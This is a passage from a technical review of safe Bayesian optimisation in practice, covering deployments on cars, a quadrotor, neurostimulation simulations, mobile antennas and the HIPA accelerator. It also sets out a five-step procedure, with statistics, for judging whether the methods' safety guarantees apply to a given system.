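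The final scale factor of 0.83 was lower than the 0.9 the team had found by hand. In simulation, ten runs of 50 laps ended at a median of 0.94, or 0.90 when the brakes had a 30% error. The paper gives no count of violations for these runs. The car also relied on a separate stability control system to keep it from spinning, so the safety of a lap did not depend on the Gaussian process alone.

### Drives, controller design and legged robots

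According to Menn and colleagues, fitting the model's hyperparameters to the data led to safety violations in two more studies. König and colleagues (2021) tuned a rotational drive, and Dörschel and colleagues (2021) worked on controller design. The explanation is plausible, because early data from a small region can make the whole system look smooth.

Both claims are second-hand, and Menn and colleagues do not say how many violations there were or how serious they were. Later in the paper, they cite the Dörschel study and the race car as reports of violations, but not the König study. The claim about the Dörschel study is somewhat better supported, because Menn and colleagues thank one of its co-authors, David Stenger, for discussing their paper. Stenger and colleagues count the drive, but not the controller-design study, among their hardware experiments.

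*Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) describes how Widmer and colleagues (2023) used safe Bayesian optimisation to tune the gait and feedback parameters of a legged robot in the real world. Stenger and colleagues add that Widmer and colleagues fixed the hyperparameters in advance and let the best settings depend on the robot's operating conditions. The deployment is well known, but it adds little evidence about safety because these descriptions do not establish how often the method broke a constraint.

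Other researchers working on legged robots accept failures and learn from them. Marco and colleagues (2021), for example, learned a robot's joint settings and its failure constraints at the same time. Accepting failures is sensible if a fall does little damage.

### Brain and spinal cord stimulation

Electrical stimulation of the nervous system seems well suited to safe optimisation because the best settings differ between patients, and slightly too much current in the wrong place can cause a seizure. However, although this literature often mentions medicine, there is much less evidence from patients than that suggests.

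Stenger and colleagues list 17 medical hardware studies in their review, including work on exoskeletons, prostheses and neurostimulation, and 16 hardware studies with safe exploration. No study appears in both lists. They do not claim to cover every journal, and they omit the clinical experiments with spinal cord stimulation that Sui, Zhuang and colleagues reported in 2018 when they introduced StageOpt. Spinal cord stimulation was also one of the applications in the original SafeOpt paper.

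*Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* (Dastin-van Rijn and Widge, 2025) used simulations to study how optimisation can fail in deep brain stimulation, which delivers current through implanted electrodes. The simulations modelled a patient's response to two parameters, the amplitude and duration of each current pulse, with ranges based on earlier experiments in rodents. Each run had 1,200 tests, in eight sessions of 150. The optimiser's model used a Matérn 5/2 kernel and re-estimated its length scale after every session.

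Dastin-van Rijn and Widge defined safety as a limit on the combination of amplitude and pulse duration, because how well a patient tolerates stimulation depends on the electric charge it delivers. They gave the optimiser the exact limit, so it could not choose an unsafe setting. The failures in their paper's title are failures to find the best treatment, not safety violations. They note that doctors would know such a limit in advance for some treatments, and refer to SafeOpt-type methods for the others.

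#### Weak signals

Noise was the main problem. The simulations measured the strength of a treatment effect by Cohen's d, the change in the average response divided by the standard deviation of the noise. In an earlier study of patients, deep brain stimulation shortened reaction times with a d of only 0.185. When the largest possible effect had a d below 0.3, standard Bayesian optimisation did not reliably find the best settings. A modified method that avoids the edges of the parameter range still worked at a d of 0.1.

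Such noise would be a bigger problem for a method that had to learn the safety limit. If a setting's safety margin were 0.2 noise standard deviations, then at β = 2 the method would need about (2/0.2)² = 100 measurements at that setting before its worst-case estimate cleared the limit. Constraints on a patient's mood, attention or reaction time may therefore be impractical for SafeOpt, while limits on electric charge or on a clear physical response would be much easier to use.

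The standard optimisers failed because they too often tested the edges of the permitted range, where the model was most uncertain. These tests were harmless in the simulations because the safety limit was exact. If a patient's limit is only an estimate, many of them would be at the settings where an error in that estimate is most dangerous.

### Antennas in mobile networks

In a mobile network, a violation usually means that some customers lose their connection. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026) tuned simulated antennas for Ericsson, which they describe as the first application of safe Bayesian optimisation to mobile networks. They adjusted antenna tilt or beam width, one parameter at a time. The constraint required a minimum number of users to receive an acceptable signal.

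The CoSBO method starts SafeOpt-MC with data from another part of the network. It finds the area whose performance correlates most strongly with the new area's and copies ten data points from it. In simulations of 15 networks, with ten starting points each and 60 tests per run, CoSBO found the best tilt about seven tests earlier than SafeOpt-MC alone. In a live network, where one test can take a day, that would save about a week.

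The paper states that CoSBO maintains formal safety guarantees but reports no count of violations. Several details of the method also cast doubt on the guarantees:

- **The confidence multiplier is a constant.** Castell Blasco and Bouton set β = 2. Their formula multiplies the standard deviation by the square root of β, so if the software follows it, the multiplier is only 1.41.
- **The correlation concerns the wrong quantity.** CoSBO compares how well two areas perform as their beam width changes. It then assumes that coverage in the two areas also responds similarly to tilt.
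- **Correlation ignores the overall level.** If coverage in one area is always 20 percentage points lower than in another, the two are still perfectly correlated. A tilt that satisfies the constraint in one may violate it in the other.
- **The copied data can create new safe regions.** In one example, they produced three separate regions that the model classed as safe. Data from another antenna cannot establish that these starting points are safe on the new one.

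CoSBO gives the copied data less weight if the correlation is low, and Castell Blasco and Bouton suggest requiring a minimum correlation in future. When they deliberately chose poorly correlated areas, CoSBO still found good settings about as quickly as SafeOpt-MC, but this comparison measured only performance and not safety.

The simulations also used information that a live network would not provide. The researchers rescaled every function with its true minimum and maximum, although they suggest estimating these from historical data in practice. They used a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 1. In an appendix, they tried a length scale of 4 and warned that it increases the risk of selecting unsafe settings, but they did not report whether that happened.

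If a network operator can tolerate a brief loss of coverage in a small area, a guarantee that limits the rate of violations may suit this problem better than SafeOpt's stricter aim. The operator would still need to count the violations to know whether the method meets that guarantee.

### Why published runs may look too safe

Published results may understate how often safe Bayesian optimisation breaks its constraints. A researcher whose robot crashes during a trial will often change the settings and try again. If the paper reports only the final run, the method appears to have worked the first time. Suppose 30% of all runs break a constraint, and researchers publish all of the clean runs but only a quarter of the others. Violations would then appear in fewer than 10% of the published runs. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real ones for safe Bayesian optimisation.

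Even published violations can be hard to find. The abstracts mention neither the race car's violations nor the quadrotor's crash. The race car's violations appear in a figure caption, while the thesis summarises the paper as showing cautious exploration "without violating the safety metrics". The quadrotor's crash appears in the explanation of why the next experiment needed another constraint.

Violations during preliminary tests to find a suitable length scale can also go unreported. Berkenkamp and colleagues state that fixing the hyperparameters in advance requires intuition about the process. An engineer who is new to a machine may lack that intuition, which could make the same method less safe.

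Stenger and colleagues point out that researchers in control and robotics often evaluate their methods on individual case studies. This makes it hard to tell whether a method works more generally or the result depends on favourable design choices. Six of the 16 hardware studies with safe exploration used laboratory demonstrators such as drones, pendulums and miniature cars. These machines are useful for finding faults in a method, but their owners can often afford a crash, so they have less reason to be careful than the operator of an expensive machine.

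Small samples add to the uncertainty. The Opel had two runs, both without a safety violation. If the runs were independent and equally risky, they would rule out only violation rates above 78% per run, with 95% confidence. The calculation cannot simply use the 28 individual tests instead, because each test depends on the ones before it.

Some biases can make safe Bayesian optimisation look less safe than it is. Researchers who want to show that SafeOpt can fail have a reason to choose difficult functions, as Fiedler and colleagues did for their headline result. A strict limit can also make a harmless test count as a violation, as on the race car. The SafeOpt runs without violations on the simulated Opel are valuable because researchers who had criticised the method reported them.

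The published cases show that SafeOpt-type methods can tune real machines without violations when experienced researchers choose the constraints and model settings. How often this succeeds is unknown, because nobody has counted the unsuccessful attempts.

### The deployments compared

"SE" stands for the squared exponential kernel, and dashes mark missing values. Tests are per run.

| System and source | Setting | Parameters | Tests | β and kernel | Violations | Who counted |
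|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, first controller (Berkenkamp and colleagues) | Hardware | 2 | 30 | 2, Matérn 3/2 | None | The developers |
| Quadrotor, second controller, safety defined by performance (same study) | Hardware | 2 | – | 2, Matérn 3/2 | A serious crash ended the run | The developers |
| Quadrotor, second controller, with a limit on angular velocity (same study) | Hardware | 2 | – | 2, Matérn 3/2 | None | The developers |
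| Opel test car, first run (Menn and colleagues) | Hardware | 1 | 15 | β not used for safety, Matérn 5/2 | None | The developers |
| Opel test car, second run (same study) | Hardware | 3 | 13 | β not used for safety, Matérn 5/2 | None | The developers |
| Opel with SafeOpt-MC (same study) | Simulation, 100 runs per task | 1, 2 or 3 | – | β not listed, Matérn 5/2 | None | Developers of a competing method |
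| Race car (Wischnewski) | Hardware | 1 | 14 | 2 or 3, Matérn 3/2 | Some laps exceeded the wheel-slip limit | The developers, without a total |
| Rotational drive (König and colleagues, 2021) | Hardware | – | – | 2, kernel – | Yes, according to Menn and colleagues | Second-hand report |
| Controller design (Dörschel and colleagues, 2021) | – | – | – | 3, kernel – | Yes, according to Menn and colleagues | Second-hand report |
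| Legged robot (Widmer and colleagues, 2023) | Hardware | – | – | – | – | – |
| Deep brain stimulation (Dastin-van Rijn and Widge) | Simulation | 2 | 1,200 | β not used for safety, Matérn 5/2 | Impossible, because the optimiser knew the limit | Not applicable |
| Mobile antennas (Castell Blasco and Bouton) | Simulation, 150 runs per parameter | 1 | 60 | 2 (multiplier 1.41 by the printed formula), SE | No count reported | Nobody |

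## How to judge whether a guarantee applies to a given system

Engineers cannot tell from published results how often safe tuning would fail on a new machine, so they have to check whether the guarantee applies to their own system. They can do this in five steps. The first two require only the paper and the source code, and are often enough to answer the question without considering the physics of the machine.

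### Step 1: Write down the promise

A complete promise fits into one sentence, such as "With at least 99% probability, no lap in a run of up to 50 takes the car more than 2 metres off its line." It names the quantity, the limit, the tests it covers and the probability. Without these details, a claim that a method is "95% safe" over 50 laps could mean any of the following:

- The chance of any violation in the whole run is at most 5%.
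- Each lap has a 5% chance of a violation. If the laps are independent, the run then has a 92% chance of including at least one.
- The violation rate is at most 5%, which allows two violations in every run.

The sentence should also specify whether the limit applies to every lap or to the average lap at each setting. SafeOpt's theorem covers only the average, so a promise about every lap needs an extra margin for variation between laps.

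### Step 2: Compare the code with the theorem

The theorem applies to a particular algorithm, and the software may run a different one. To check the confidence multiplier, the engineer can have the program print β after every test. A constant β breaks the sixth premise unless someone can show that it is large enough. If the program computes β, the engineer can check it against the earlier worked example, where β is 4.72 after one measurement with B = 1, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01.

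The next thing to look for is any command that refits the length scale or other hyperparameters during the run. Automatic rescaling of the measurements has a similar effect and is easier to overlook. Stenger and colleagues recommend normalising all outputs to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one for Bayesian optimisation in general, but this can be dangerous for a safety constraint. If the first two laps give margins of 1.5 and 1.4 metres, the model with normalised outputs predicts a margin of 1.45 metres at every setting far from those tested, with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres. The worst case at β = 2 is 1.35 metres, so all of those distant controllers count as safe.

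Menn and colleagues rescaled only the performance score during the run. Kirschner and colleagues normalised each constraint signal by its limit, which they knew in advance. Neither choice causes this problem.

The engineer should then find the line of code that adds settings to the safe set. The original SafeOpt theorem requires the Lipschitz step. If the code checks only each setting's own worst case, the relevant theorem is the one by Berkenkamp and colleagues. In a LoSBO-type method, the code must measure the distance from the setting that produced the reading. The engineer should also check what the program does when no setting qualifies, because trying the least risky candidate would invalidate the proof.

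### Step 3: State the evidence for each premise

The evidence must exist before the first test, since Fiedler and colleagues rule out any tuning phase on the real machine.

| Premise | Possible evidence before the first test | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe starting set | Long operation at these settings under the same conditions | A violation when someone repeats a starting setting |
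| Kernel and length scale | Simulated sweeps that continue past the safety limit | A jump, or a kink that the kernel does not allow |
| Norm bound or Lipschitz constant | Physical limits on the response, or the same sweeps | Two readings that differ by more than the bound allows |
| Noise model | Repeated trials and sensor tests | An error beyond the stated bound, or more scatter near the limit |
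| Unchanging system | Repeated trials on different days and at different temperatures | A shift in the average at the same setting |
| Correct β | The source code and a test case | A printed value below the formula's value |

In their short paper for control engineers, Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving the Lipschitz constant from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Estimating it from simulations on a grid tends to give too low a value, because the function may be steepest between grid points, so the engineer has to add a margin and explain its size.

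Small doubts about individual premises add up. If an engineer is 95% sure of each of the six, the probability that all of them hold could be as low as 70%.

### Step 4: Try to refute the premises

Earlier data can show that an assumed Lipschitz constant is too low. Suppose two old laps at settings 0.05 apart gave margins of 1.5 and 0.6 metres, each accurate to within 0.1 metres. The true margins differ by at least 0.7 metres, so the average slope between the two settings is at least 14 metres per unit, and a Lipschitz constant of 10 is too low.

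Next, the engineer can run the complete software a few hundred times on a simulator, with the same starting settings and budget as on the real machine. If no violations occur, the engineer can make the simulated system steeper, noisier or less stable over time until they do. An expert can then judge whether the real machine could be that difficult.

The engineer should also repeat the runs with length scales that are deliberately too long or too short. It helps to translate each length scale into a slope that an expert can judge. The following table does this for the steering example, after one lap with a margin of 1.5 metres, using the lower-bound rule at β = 2:

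| Length scale | Farthest setting the next lap may use | Average fall in margin that would use up the 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.066 units away | 22.8 metres per unit |
| 0.2 | 0.132 units away | 11.4 metres per unit |
| 0.4 | 0.263 units away | 5.7 metres per unit |

Someone who thinks the margin could fall by 10 metres per unit should reject a length scale of 0.4. This check covers only the first step and does not replace the norm bound, but it lets a person who knows the car spot a dangerous choice.

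Passing all these checks does not prove the premises, because each check rules out only the errors it could have revealed. Data from safe operation may miss a steep drop just outside the safe region, and a simulator may omit the effect that makes the real system dangerous, such as a tyre losing its grip. One failed check, however, is enough to reject a premise.

### Step 5: Ask what stops the system

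The engineer should work out what would happen if the optimiser's model were wrong. An interlock, a backup controller or a person may be able to intervene, but whichever does must detect the danger without relying on that model, and preferably without using the same sensor as the optimiser.

Intervention must also come in time. If a bad controller turns a car 5 degrees away from its line at 55 km/h, the car drifts sideways at 1.3 metres per second. If the driver needs one second to react, the car drifts another 1.3 metres before the correction starts. The limit for intervention must therefore be at least 1.3 metres from the nearest obstacle, plus room for the correction itself.

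An interlock's reliability is often easier to demonstrate than the optimiser's, because engineers can trigger many interlocks with artificial signals that put nothing at risk. The UK's Sizewell B nuclear power plant set a target of at most one failure per 1,000 demands for the software-based part of its protection system. Demonstrating that level with 95% confidence would take 2,995 independent trials without a failure. If 4% of tuning runs caused a violation and the interlock failed independently once in 1,000 demands, it would fail to stop a violation in about one run in 25,000.

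### What clean runs prove

A record without violations still leaves a range of violation rates possible. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the formula for small clinical trials in which no patient is harmed. After n independent trials without an event, the upper limit on the event rate at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent clean trials | Violation rate still possible at 95% confidence |
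|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 28 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial recorded no harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. In safe tuning, the software may record no violations because it missed one, for instance when the machine stopped before the measurement could be saved.

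For SafeOpt, each trial in the table must be a whole run, because the guarantee bounds the chance of any violation in a run. If each run has 15 laps, the 299 clean runs in the last row take 4,485 laps. One violation raises the requirement to 473 runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) also found that each failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a reliability claim.

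All the runs must use the same car and length scale, and each must start without data from earlier runs. Even many runs without a violation cannot prove a deterministic guarantee, because the next run could still contain one.

#### Why tests within a run are not independent

The algorithm chooses each setting based on earlier results. The first tests usually stay close to a setting known to be safe, so they are less likely to violate the safety limit than later tests near it. All the tests share a length scale, bounds and sensors. If one of these is wrong, the error may cause no violations in the first 20 tests and several in the next five.

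Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how much this can matter. They use a model with two numbers, the overall failure rate and the probability that another failure follows a failure. With an overall violation rate of 10%, their formula gives these results:

| Probability that another violation follows a violation | Chance of 28 clean tests |
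|---|---|
| 10% (independent tests) | 5% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 90% | 67% |
| 100% | 90% |

If a violation is always followed by another, 28 clean tests are no more informative than one. The model assumes a constant risk, so it cannot represent a search that moves towards a limit, but it shows how dependence between tests can make a clean record seem like stronger evidence than it is.

Salako and Zhao also calculated the lowest confidence that an assessor could justify if the tests might be positively correlated. This confidence first rose as failure-free tests accumulated, then fell towards zero. Even a reliable system will eventually fail if the tests are independent, so a very long record without failures becomes easier to explain by tests that keep repeating the same easy case. This is a worst-case result, and an assessor can avoid it by showing that the tests are varied.

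### Verdict on the HIPA accelerator

The guarantee does not apply to the HIPA runs. Kirschner and colleagues define a procedure as safe if all its tests satisfy every constraint with very high probability. Their software fails Step 2 because it uses a constant multiplier of 1, whereas the theorem's formula always gives more than 3. The printed formula for the standard deviation also leaves out measurement noise, which would leave the model with no uncertainty about any setting it has tested. This may be a misprint, but only the code could show whether it is.

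Correcting the multiplier would slow the search. In the earlier example of a signal at half its limit, the norm is at least 0.5, so β must be at least 3.5. The largest permitted change to one magnet would then fall from 7.6% of its range to 2.2%, before allowing for noise or a larger norm.

The evidence for cautious behaviour is better. Kirschner and colleagues let each magnet's current vary by 2 amperes in either direction, a typical range for manual tuning. Operators probably have more experience with changing one or a few magnets than with arbitrary combinations of all 16. At full intensity, the interlock stopped one of the three runs that used the safety rule. If these runs were independent and equally risky, the 90% confidence interval for the rate of interlock stops is 2% to 86%.

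Kirschner and colleagues conclude that safe Bayesian optimisation is much less likely to cause violations than the alternatives. That is plausible, but it is not a guarantee. On HIPA, the method should count as cautious search backed by an interlock. It is a reasonable way to tune the machine if the operators can accept an occasional stop, and they should add the safety margin and separate constraints that the full-intensity runs lacked.

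### Verdict on the Opel test car

The Opel is a closer case because its theorem depends only on the Lipschitz constants and error bounds, not on β or the length scale. Before relying on the theorem, a user should check that the code measures distances as the proof does, since the printed rule measures them differently.

The evidence for the Lipschitz constants is incomplete. Menn and colleagues set the constant for the distance from the planned line to 4 metres per unit when they tuned one parameter and 10 when they tuned all three. The increase makes sense because freeing more parameters can only make the steepest possible slope larger. However, they set the constant for the turning rate to 1.5 in both runs and do not explain why the car needed only half the value of 3 used in simulation.

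If the true slope was 3, the car could have broken the limit of 0.2 radians per second. In the earlier example, with an error bound of 0.1 radians per second, the method could move 0.067 units after a lap with no measured turning. The turning rate at the new setting could then reach 0.3 radians per second.

The communication faults create another gap, but Menn and colleagues could check the recovered readings against the error bound.

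The absence of observed violations does not fill these gaps. Even if the tests and runs had been independent, 28 tests without a violation would still be consistent with a violation rate of up to 10% per test, and two runs without a violation would be consistent with a rate of up to 78% per run. The runs were not independent, because the first supplied the starting settings for the second. A copilot could inspect the plots, but the paper does not explain how anyone would have stopped the car in an emergency.

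The guarantee could apply to the Opel, but the published evidence does not show that it does. The case would be much stronger with a justified turning-rate constant, a check of the logged readings and a tested way to take over the steering. Until then, the clean laps are evidence only of cautious behaviour.

### Do the premises have to be proven?

It would be unreasonable to reject a guarantee merely because its premises are unproven. Menn and colleagues say that any learning method with safety guarantees needs assumptions, which typically cannot be proven. An engineer might say the same of every engineering guarantee, and object that this procedure therefore sets an impossible standard.

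Menn and colleagues propose the more practical standard that people who know the application must be able to judge whether a premise is realistic. A vehicle engineer can consider whether changing the steering gain could reduce the car's margin by 10 metres per unit of gain, and the engineer's colleagues can challenge the answer with a simulation or measurement. Few engineers could judge whether the RKHS norm of the margin is below 5.

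Lipschitz constants meet this standard better than norm bounds do, but a constant that people can understand can still be wrong. Stenger and colleagues note that finding a valid one is not trivial, and it becomes harder as the number of parameters grows.

The objection also does not make a guarantee apply when its premises are known to be false. At HIPA, the multiplier was below the required value, and expert judgement about the accelerator cannot change that.

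### When cautious behaviour is enough

Cautious search with an interlock is enough if all of these conditions hold:

- The interlock detects every serious kind of harm that the search could cause.
- It acts before the harm becomes unacceptable, and someone has tested it under realistic conditions.
- The owner can afford the stops, even if they turn out to be more frequent than expected.
- Repeated small violations do not cause damage that builds up unnoticed.

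HIPA probably meets these conditions if its operators use the warning limits and end a run the first time an interlock trips. Each run then causes at most one stop. A laboratory robot with padded surroundings and an emergency stop may also meet them. In such cases, a norm bound that nobody can justify adds little protection, and testing the interlock is a better use of the engineer's time.

Cautious behaviour is not enough when the first violation can do serious harm before anything stops it. Switching off a nerve stimulator after it has caused a seizure does not undo the seizure. A car close to a wall may hit it before the driver can react. An interlock also does not protect against slow damage that its sensors cannot detect, such as the demagnetisation of magnets in a free-electron laser.

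For these systems, the engineer needs either a guarantee whose assumptions experts have examined and found realistic, or a search region where every setting is already known to be safe. If neither is available, the search should stay in simulation or on expendable equipment. Experts should then approve each setting individually before it is used on the real system.
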